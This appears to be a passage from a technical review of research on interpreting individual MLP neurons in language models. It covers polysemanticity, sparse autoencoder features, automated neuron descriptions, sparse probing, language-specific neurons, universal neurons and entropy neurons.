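In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the bias towards strong activations. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron, which became a standard example of polysemanticity, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on the layer's activations and concentrated on one with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

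For each neuron or feature, the researchers divided the range from zero to its maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of them, acting as annotator, rated how well a single explanation fit the examples without knowing which came from neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

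The gap between features and neurons was smaller for effects on the output. Anthropic's model Claude read an explanation of when a neuron or feature was active, then judged whether that neuron or feature made a given token more likely. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One feature, for Arabic script, is a good example of a distributed representation. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script this selectively. The feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity most closely followed the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part. The researchers searched the top 20 passages of every neuron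 for Arabic script and found only one passage containing it. Someone reading only neurons' top passages would conclude that the model had no representation of Arabic.

The ratings cover only 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. SAE training penalises activity, so a feature usually fires on less text than a neuron does. That should make features easier to describe, whether or not the model uses them as units. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction also lost 21% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides.

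Bricken and colleagues also give a reason why neurons might be polysemantic without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and found that individual neurons still responded to several things. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and text that contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines the next token.

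If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated features. Reading the neuron's top passages would correctly show that it is polysemantic, but would not show that the layer stores more concepts than it has neurons.

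### Descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved on the OpenAI method and applied it to a much newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The research group Transluce published their descriptions of both poles of every neuron. For each pole, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions based on 10 to 20 top passages, and a fine-tuned simulator picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

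On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The simulator was trained on similar automated descriptions, which may have raised the automated descriptions' scores. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. Both are well above the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, but the models, the text and the mix of passages differ, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better descriptions.

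Some neurons that look generic have a simple description. The top passages for neuron 8883 in the last layer included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian message about sets of data, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about dark matter. A candidate description that the neuron responds to terms from technical information or official documents scored 0.01, while one that it responds to word fragments like "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Because the passages share a sequence of letters and not a topic, a reader who expected a topic would have called this neuron polysemantic.

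Describing a neuron's positive and negative activations separately also helped. One neuron's most negative activations were on text about places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive were on text that mentioned the eastern Sierra or the East Coast. Pooled, these texts would look like miscellaneous travel writing.

Users of Transluce's tools found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues suggest that superposition might be the cause, but they based their descriptions on the strongest activations and scored them mostly on strong activations too, so a weak response to unrelated text would hardly have affected the score. *NeuronScope*, a later method, sorts a neuron's activating text into groups and describes each group separately to allow for several meanings. In 2026, Tigges and colleagues extended automated description to a Qwen model.

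### How strong activations hide weak ones

A hypothetical neuron shows how large this effect can be. Its activation is 10 on legal terms. On other tokens, it is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for reasons unrelated to law. A simulator given the description "legal terms" predicts 10 on legal terms and 0 everywhere else.

| | Mostly top-activating passages | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are legal terms | 5% | 0.1% |
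| Share of tokens with activation above zero | 52.5% | about 50% |
| Share of total activation due to legal terms | 34% | 1% |
| Score of the description "legal terms" | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Both columns use the same neuron and the same description. In the first, legal terms are common enough that they cause most of the variation in activation, and the score is excellent. In ordinary text, the description leaves out 99% of the neuron's total activation. That 99% might be noise or a small share of many distributed concepts, and we can't tell which from the passages that activate the neuron most.

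The score has the opposite problem with a neuron whose activation is nearly the same on every token. "Fires on everything" would describe it accurately, and a simulator would correctly predict a constant. But correlation with a constant is undefined, and Bricken and colleagues recorded such cases as zero. The neurons most likely to act as a fixed offset can therefore score zero even when their descriptions are right.

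Human checks often have the same bias. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out that crowdsourced evaluations of neuron descriptions, which are common in research on image models, typically show people only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. This tests whether those inputs fit the description, but not whether other inputs that fit it also activate the neuron, or whether the description covers weaker activations.

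### Descriptions of networks that have learned nothing

An accurate description also doesn't prove that a unit represents something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A Llama model wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the feature.

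In the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores. The gap was wider in small models, which is consistent with earlier work in which Bricken and colleagues could tell trained and random versions of their one-layer model apart. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding in a trained model, scores dropped almost to chance.

That last result suggests that the good scores come from directions that respond to one word and little else. Even a random network has some of these, because a given word always starts from the same embedding. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on it, they found features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature". "Fires on the word 'nature'" correctly describes such a feature, even though the model didn't have to learn anything to produce it.

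Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, most features were tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. But in the trained networks, the strongest activations were spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those features represented something more abstract than individual words. By this measure, a unit that responds to varied text may reflect more learning than one that is easy to describe.

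These experiments tested SAE features of the residual stream, so they don't show how descriptions of MLP neurons would score in a random network. But they give a reason for caution about neurons whose top passages seem unrelated. An untrained neuron with random weights responds to whatever tokens have vectors that happen to align with those weights, and these tokens may have nothing in common. Unrelated top passages in a trained model therefore don't by themselves show that training stored several concepts in the neuron.

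## One neuron or many for a concept: sparse probing in Pythia models

Researchers can read a neuron's top passages to look for a concept that fits it. In sparse probing, they start instead with a concept that people have labelled in text and look for the neurons that best reveal it. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and a sparse probe can use only a few of them. The concept may be localised if one neuron is enough to detect it, or distributed if the score keeps rising as the probe gets more neurons.

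### How the method works

To probe for a concept such as French, researchers collect passages in French and in other languages, run the model on them and record the activation of every neuron in one layer. They choose k neurons and fit a logistic regression probe, which multiplies each of the k activations by a weight, adds the results and classifies the passage as French if the sum passes a threshold. With k = 1, the probe is just a cutoff on one neuron's activation. They test the probe on new passages, then repeat the process for larger k and for every layer.

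Choosing the neurons well is hard because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains more than 10²¹ sets of eight. One shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between French and other text, and keep the top k. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* compared this shortcut with slower methods, including a search for the provably best set, and the methods' average scores never differed by more than about 0.02.

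The score is called F1 and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's "French" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the French examples that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers studied seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. They probed for more than 100 concepts in ten categories, such as programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and people's occupations. The table gives the average F1 over models and concepts, using the best layer in each case.

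| Neurons allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the largest difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

One well-chosen neuron did better than eight random ones, and adding seven more well-chosen neurons raised the score by only 0.06. Eight random neurons still did fairly well. A probe that always answered yes would score between 0.2 and 0.67, depending on how common the concept is in its test set. Many neurons therefore carry some information about a typical concept, though a few carry much more. That information may only reflect something that tends to accompany the concept, and the scores are averages over concepts that behave very differently.

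### A neuron for French and three neurons for "social security"

The best candidates for representation by a single neuron were properties of a whole passage, such as being in French or being Python code. These neurons were mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in Pythia 1B fires on the keyword "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages that use it. This neuron may help the model distinguish identical tokens that need different continuations.

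Setting these neurons' activations to zero (zero ablation) made predictions worse in the context each one detects and had almost no effect elsewhere. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, the increase was 40 times smaller, at 0.2%. A neuron can therefore detect French very well without the model depending on it much, perhaps because other neurons detect French too.

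Later layers use such neurons. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron that fires on German text. They found neurons in late layers that recognise and continue common German word sequences, but only when the German neuron is active. They also found that many neurons like the German one appear early in training and later disappear.

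Results differed for word pairs in early layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tests 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For example, the probe had to distinguish "social security" from "social" followed by another word and from "security" preceded by another word. Many single neurons made these distinctions almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences.

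One of these neurons, in the smallest model, fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". But of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 were the fragment "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe".

For "social security", the researchers found three neurons in the same layer that all fire on the phrase. Each also fires on other text, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

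A simplified example shows why the sum works. Suppose each of the three neurons activates at 1 on "social security" and on about a thousand other pairs, but no other pair activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a cutoff of 2 identifies it. If each pair is assigned three neurons and no two pairs share more than one, a layer of 2,048 neurons could represent almost 700,000 pairs. Only one pair can end at a given token, so two pairs never interfere by appearing at once. The real capacity is probably much lower, because each neuron's weights would have to pick out about a thousand unrelated pairs cleanly.

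This would be superposition, but 21 compound words are far fewer than the neurons in a layer. The claim that there are more concepts than neurons is based on how many names and phrases models seem to recognise, and Linsefors disputes that argument.

The weights provide some further evidence. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which can filter out interference, as in the toy models. However, the calculation that predicts this pattern describes superposition in the residual stream, not in the neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern could have another cause.

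### How the results change with model size

On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons representing parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size, and the smallest models used the fewest neurons for a few simple properties of the text.

The researchers suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects. Larger models learn rarer concepts, some of which get their own neuron, but they may also split a broad concept into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and online shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons in the large model, even though each has a clearer meaning than the small model's single neuron.

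A concept that needs several neurons isn't necessarily stored in polysemantic ones. "Athlete" could be a union of neurons for different sports, only one of which would fire for any given athlete. Polysemantic neurons that jointly represent "athlete" would instead fire together. But checking whether neurons fire together doesn't distinguish these cases for a combined concept such as "living female soccer player", because separate neurons for living people, women and soccer would also fire together, even though each has only one meaning.

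For some concepts, the probes found no small set of neurons. Probes for false statements did poorly with few neurons and reached 90% accuracy only with about 1,024. The researchers think even the 1,024-neuron probe detected the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself.

### Why a high score at k = 1 can mislead

F1 depends on the examples in the test set. Suppose a set contains 1,000 French tokens and 1,000 tokens in other languages, and a neuron fires on 960 of the French tokens and 40 of the others. Precision and recall are both 960/1,000, so F1 is 0.96.

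In a million tokens of ordinary text, of which 1% are French, the neuron would fire on 9,600 of the 10,000 French tokens and 39,600 of the 990,000 others if its firing rates stayed the same. Recall would still be 0.96, but precision would be about 0.20 (9,600/49,200), and F1 would fall to 0.32. About 80% of the neuron's firing would be on tokens that aren't French, which the original test barely showed.

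One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron responds to a broader concept than its label describes. In other cases, the remaining activations could be unrelated to the labeled concept.

Precision and recall are more informative when considered separately. High recall with low precision means the neuron fires on the concept and on other things, as all the compound-word neurons did. If precision is high but recall is low, the neuron's concept may be narrower than the label. In Pythia 6.9B, one neuron fires on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions, and another fires on most verbs but not on passive ones. Grammatical categories only approximately describe what either neuron detects.

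A low score at k = 1 is also ambiguous, because the probe has only one cutoff. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) found that different concepts often occupy different ranges of a single unit's values. If a concept occupies the middle range, no single cutoff can isolate it. The units in that study are entries of each layer's output vector, though, so it's unclear how common this is in MLP neurons.

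Even an accurate probe on a neuron doesn't show that the model uses that neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that ablating single neurons that predicted people's gender, occupation and whether they were alive had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by those properties. Either an earlier layer had already computed the property, or other neurons compensated for the ablated one.

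### Probing mixture-of-experts models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) applied the same method to 12 newer models and 58 concepts. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did nearly as well as any larger set. In dense models, which run the whole MLP layer on every token, single neurons did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sending each token to only a few experts makes neurons less polysemantic.

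However, the comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models. Each probe was tested only on tokens that the router had sent to its expert, so routing had already separated some examples of the concept from other tokens. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert were examples of the concept, a probe that always predicted the concept would have an F1 of 0.95. The reported score is also for the best expert in the best layer, and a model with many experts has more chances of a high score. inneratom-ai's results on routed tokens raise the same concern.

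### Concepts as groups of neurons

Sparse probing can find only the concepts that researchers have thought to label. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked for groups of neurons without labels. They recorded one layer's activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as a product of two smaller matrices:

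A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern over neurons. Each column of Y gives the nonnegative amount of every feature on one token. An algorithm updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared error. It also sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero, so each feature is a small group of neurons with fixed proportions.

Suppose one feature is the activation pattern (3, 1, 0) across three neurons and another is (3, 0, 1). A token with activations (6, 2, 0) contains two units of the first feature, and a token with (6, 0, 2) contains two units of the second. The first neuron has an activation of 6 on both tokens, so it represents what the features have in common and can't distinguish them. The tokens differ only in the activations of the other two neurons.

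Days of the week seem to work much like this in GPT-2 Large, with each day represented partly by a general weekday pattern and partly by a pattern of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified the neurons that all seven weekday features shared, which raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged to only one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases.

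In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, more than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to text that matched their description than to neutral text. Publicly available SAEs did about as well. Shafran and colleagues also amplified features while the model continued the prompt "I think that", and had GPT-4o-mini rate how clearly the output expressed the intended concept. On this test, the features did better than SAEs in every layer tested, and often did as well as directions computed from labelled examples.

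These results show that small groups of neurons can have a recognisable effect, but not that the model stores concepts in small groups, because the method forces the features to be sparse. They also can't show superposition, because Shafran and colleagues extracted at most 400 features at a time, far fewer than the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Splitting one neuron into several concepts

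Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, instead started from a single neuron and split its weights into parts. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies one of the neuron's weight vectors by the matrix that produces the model's logits, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For an output vector, the scores show which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. ROTATE doesn't require running the model on any text.

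The method relies on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed the scores are. It is the average fourth power of the scores' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. A vector that raised the score of one token in 100 and left the others unchanged would have a kurtosis of about 98. High kurtosis therefore means that a vector strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest.

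Avrahamy and colleagues suspected that this is typical of neurons with one clear concept. They took neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

Starting from a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

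−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours directions that affect few tokens, and the rest keeps v close to w. λ sets the balance between them. After finding one such direction, called a vocabulary channel, the method hides the tokens that stand out in it and searches again. Avrahamy and colleagues chose to run 50 rounds per weight vector, so the number of rounds doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron has.

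The tests covered 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. For each channel, a language model wrote a description and then text to match it. Depending on the layer, the matching text activated the neuron significantly more than neutral text for 46 to 71% of channels, compared with 33 to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders. Given a passage that strongly activated the neuron and five descriptions, a language model chose the right channel 49 to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The channels clearly capture part of what these neurons do, but they leave much unexplained.

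Removing a channel from the neuron's reading weights drove the neuron's activation towards zero on passages assigned to that channel and barely changed it on other passages. This result partly follows from the method, because each passage was assigned to the channel that overlapped with it most. On the output side, removing a channel made its tokens 87 to 90% less frequent when the model decoded the neuron's output vector into words, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

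The channels also help with weaker activations. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge model chose descriptions built from channels over those by Choi and colleagues in 63 to 69% of comparisons.

### Finding language neurons without a threshold

The search for specialised neurons can depend heavily on what counts as firing, as work on language neurons shows. Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced a measure called LAPE in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It compares how often a neuron is active in each language and picks neurons whose activity is concentrated in one or a few. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics* and found that these neurons cluster in deeper layers and that related languages share some of them.

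But a neuron that is mostly active in one language may contribute little to the model's performance in that language. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) zeroed the neurons that LAPE linked to Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B, and accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.3%. When they chose neurons by their estimated contribution to the output, accuracy fell to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same ablation lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.8% to 35.2%, so the neurons weren't exclusive to Vietnamese. The method failed for Chinese, where zeroing its chosen neurons lowered accuracy on a Chinese test by 1.6 points, while zeroing as many random neurons lowered it by 3.

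LAPE counts a neuron as active whenever its value is positive, which can hide large differences between languages. For example, it counts a neuron as inactive in every language if its value is −3 on English and −0.2 on everything else, and as active in every language if its value is 4 on French and 1 on everything else.

A method from September 2026 avoids the threshold by comparing whole distributions of activations. For each neuron, it measures the overlap between the distributions for every pair of languages, then groups languages with similar distributions. If one language ends up in a group by itself, the neuron is specific to that language.

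In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing these neurons' activations with their averages from other languages lowered reading-test accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points, with almost no effect on other languages. LAPE's neurons caused a drop of 2.8 points, though there were about 1.5 times as many. Shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations did about 1% as much damage to the model's predictions. Among the English neurons in the two models tested, 63 to 72% had a negative average on English text, so counting positive values would have missed them. Almost no neurons were specific to Chinese, because most candidates responded similarly to Japanese.

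The result also depends on which part of a gated neuron researchers measure. They usually apply the threshold to the Swish factor, which is positive about 25% of the time, though this rate varies between languages. The full activation, which is the Swish factor multiplied by a second factor, is positive about half the time in every language. When the researchers selected neurons by the full activation instead, LAPE's selectivity (the damage to the target language divided by the damage to others) fell by 80%, compared with 29% for the new method. A neuron can therefore be active on half of the text in every language and still be specific to one language.

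## Neurons active on much of the text: surveys of OPT and GPT-2

Whether a neuron counts as active usually depends on a threshold, as the search for language neurons showed. Researchers don't have to choose a threshold for OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, because its MLP layers use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to exactly zero. An OPT neuron counts as active whenever its activation isn't zero.

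### A sparse first half and a denser second half

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded which neurons fired in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on over 20 million tokens of text, including Wikipedia, Reddit, code, legal documents and medical abstracts.

Many neurons in the first half of the network never fired. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, and in some layers of the largest model more than 70% of neurons are dead. The live neurons in those layers also fired less often than live neurons elsewhere. In the second half of the network, almost every neuron fired at least once. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often.

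Voita and colleagues suggest that the two halves differ in how many concepts they must represent per neuron. Early layers handle shallow patterns such as particular words. The number of these patterns is limited, so a large model can give some of them a neuron each. Later layers handle fine-grained meanings, which far outnumber the neurons, so the model has to spread them over many neurons. On this account, superposition is why neurons in the second half fire more.

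This is a conjecture, and the firing rates alone give no reason to prefer it to broad tuning or regulation of the output. The 350-million-parameter OPT model also doesn't fit it, because that model has no dead neurons, although smaller and larger ones do. It normalises the stream after each attention and MLP layer, while the others normalise it before, so sparsity seems to depend on design details as well as on the number of concepts.

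Dead neurons also matter for Linsefors's argument, which covers only models close to full capacity. A layer in which 70% of neurons never fire seems to have room to spare, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to explain why the others respond to several unrelated things. But some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Others may be accidents of training, since a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the training text gets no gradient that could revive it.

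### Token detectors

Some live neurons in the first half respond to a single word. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time that any of one to five particular tokens appears, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firing. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, or about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. The detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers cover mostly different tokens, and together they cover over 10,000. These neurons are good examples of localised representation, but they don't help explain why some neurons are active on much of the text, because even a detector for "the" would fire on only about one English word in 20.

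Over 80% of the token detectors write vectors to the residual stream that point away from the tokens that trigger them. The "weather" neuron, for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which could come next, and suppresses "weather". These neurons help remove the current token from the stream as the stream turns into a prediction of the next token.

### Neurons that respond to position

Voita and colleagues also noticed neurons that fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was about. To find others that depend on position, they measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron fires:

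I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

T is the number of positions (2,048), f_p is how often the neuron fires at position p, and f is its overall firing rate. This quantity, called mutual information, is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 for a neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second.

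Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if the value was above 0.05, which is a low threshold. A neuron that fires on 66% of tokens in the first half of a text and 34% in the second would just pass, although something other than position would determine most of its behaviour. They therefore separated strong patterns from weak ones.

Some strongly position-dependent neurons fire only before or only after a certain position. Others switch on and off repeatedly, at the same positions in Wikipedia articles, maths problems and code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these oscillating neurons have similar patterns shifted relative to one another. Together they cover every position, and all ten are needed to do so.

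Positional neurons are the clearest case of structural processing. A neuron that is active at half of all positions fires on half the tokens of any text, and the passages that activate it most would have only the token's position in common. The ten oscillating neurons are also a distributed representation, since each one only narrows down the position and together they identify it fairly precisely.

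But such neurons are rare. The ten make up about 0.3% of the neurons in their layer, and models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no oscillating neurons. The positional neurons in these larger models have vaguer patterns, so exact position probably explains little of the broad activity in those models.

Voita and colleagues trained a small model without the vectors that normally encode each token's position, and it still developed strong positional neurons, though none that oscillated. With those vectors, oscillating neurons were still absent after 150,000 training batches but present after 300,000.

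### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron is useful, a second model trained from a different random seed might develop a similar neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five replications of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium. The models of each size differed only in their random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and computed the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in each of the other four of that size. A neuron's best match in another model is the neuron with which it has the highest correlation.

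GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, so some will match fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in the other models with random directions in the same layers. They subtracted the best correlation with a random direction from the best correlation with a real neuron, then averaged the difference over the four models. They call this average excess correlation and count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.25 with random directions has an excess correlation of 0.55, so it counts as universal.

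In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. These numbers depend heavily on the cutoff, which is arbitrary. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in GPT-2 Small with 5 million tokens in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons were universal at a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

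To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test takes a property, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the property accounts for. They found these families:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where or how common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | The most common family, mostly in the first two layers |
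| Alphabet | A letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | Found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Mostly the fifth to seventh layers |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | The first three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic, language or kind of document | Numerous, but hard to test for automatically |

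The position and syntax families support structural processing. The other families mostly respond to something narrower. But some narrow triggers, such as a comma in the previous token, can occur in any kind of text, so a reader looking for a topic could easily mistake a neuron that responds to one for a generic neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues also found 105 neurons in GPT-2 Medium that respond to the token marking the start of a text. Unless researchers exclude that token, these neurons' strongest activations would come from the beginnings of arbitrary texts, and the neurons would seem to respond to everything even though they fire on one token per text.

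In later layers, the universal neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Almost all of them raise or lower the probability of a recognisable set of tokens. One lowers the probability of years between 1700 and 2050. Another raises the probability of every token that begins with a space and lowers the probability of every other token, which helps predict whether the next token starts a new word. This prediction is relevant at every token, so it would make sense for such a neuron to be active on any text.

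### The most active neurons in GPT-2 do not recur

Most universal neurons are off most of the time and fire strongly on a few tokens, because their inputs are usually negative and occasionally very large. The inputs of other neurons roughly follow a normal distribution.

The neurons with the highest firing rates are mostly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlation. This is consistent with the sparse early layers of OPT, because a layer can have a low average firing rate and still contain a few neurons that are almost always active. GPT-2 Small also has neurons in its final layer that fire on most tokens.

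Nearly all of the very active neurons have input and output vectors that point in almost opposite directions, with cosine similarities down to about −0.8. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they can't explain, but we can work out its effect. On almost every token, such a neuron shrinks the residual stream's component along its input vector. Suppose the input vector has length 1, the output vector has length 0.5, and the component is 5. Ignoring the bias and normalisation, the activation is about 5, and the neuron changes the component by 5 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −2, which leaves 3.

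These neurons could have low excess correlation whether or not they carry information. If a neuron's activation is a fixed offset plus noise, the correlation depends only on the noise, which won't match across models. If the neurons instead jointly represent something useful, each model could divide the information among its neurons differently, so that no single neuron has a counterpart in another model.

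Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The share could also be low because models divide the same concept differently. For example, one model might have a single neuron for verbs, while another has separate neurons for past and present tense. Both models' neurons would then have clear meanings but might not match well enough to count as universal.

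Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the predictions of GPT-2 Small substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means the model can do without about 94% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to reconcile with inneratom-ai's finding that Gemma 3 models had to keep more than a fifth of their neurons on each token. A replication would be needed to show that the non-universal neurons, which include the most active ones, are nearly useless.

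### How a neuron can change confidence without promoting a word

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's logit. Training penalises large weights, so a useless neuron shouldn't keep them. They called it an entropy neuron, after the measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Raising its activation made the model less confident but barely changed the ranking of the correct next token.

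In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how this happens. Before the model computes its logits, a final normalisation step divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. The stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but the matrix that turns it into logits maps about a dozen directions to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. This makes the stream longer while adding almost nothing directly to the logits, so the normalisation step shrinks the rest of the stream.

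Suppose the readable part of the stream has length 3 and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three candidate tokens. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 5.2 at right angles to that part. The stream's length is now √(3² + 5.2²), or about 6, so the normalisation step divides by twice as much and all three logits halve.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
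| Probability without the neuron | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Probability with the neuron | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The tokens stay in the same order, but the model assigns the top one a much lower probability. Checking only which tokens a neuron's output vector promotes would not reveal this change.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, first normally and then with the divisor in the normalisation step held fixed. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect of ablating the entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The normalisation step accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

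Katz and Belinkov had earlier speculated that these neurons add a constant to the residual stream, which would make their activity uninformative. The ablations are evidence against this, because mean ablation preserves a neuron's constant contribution, yet the predictions still changed.

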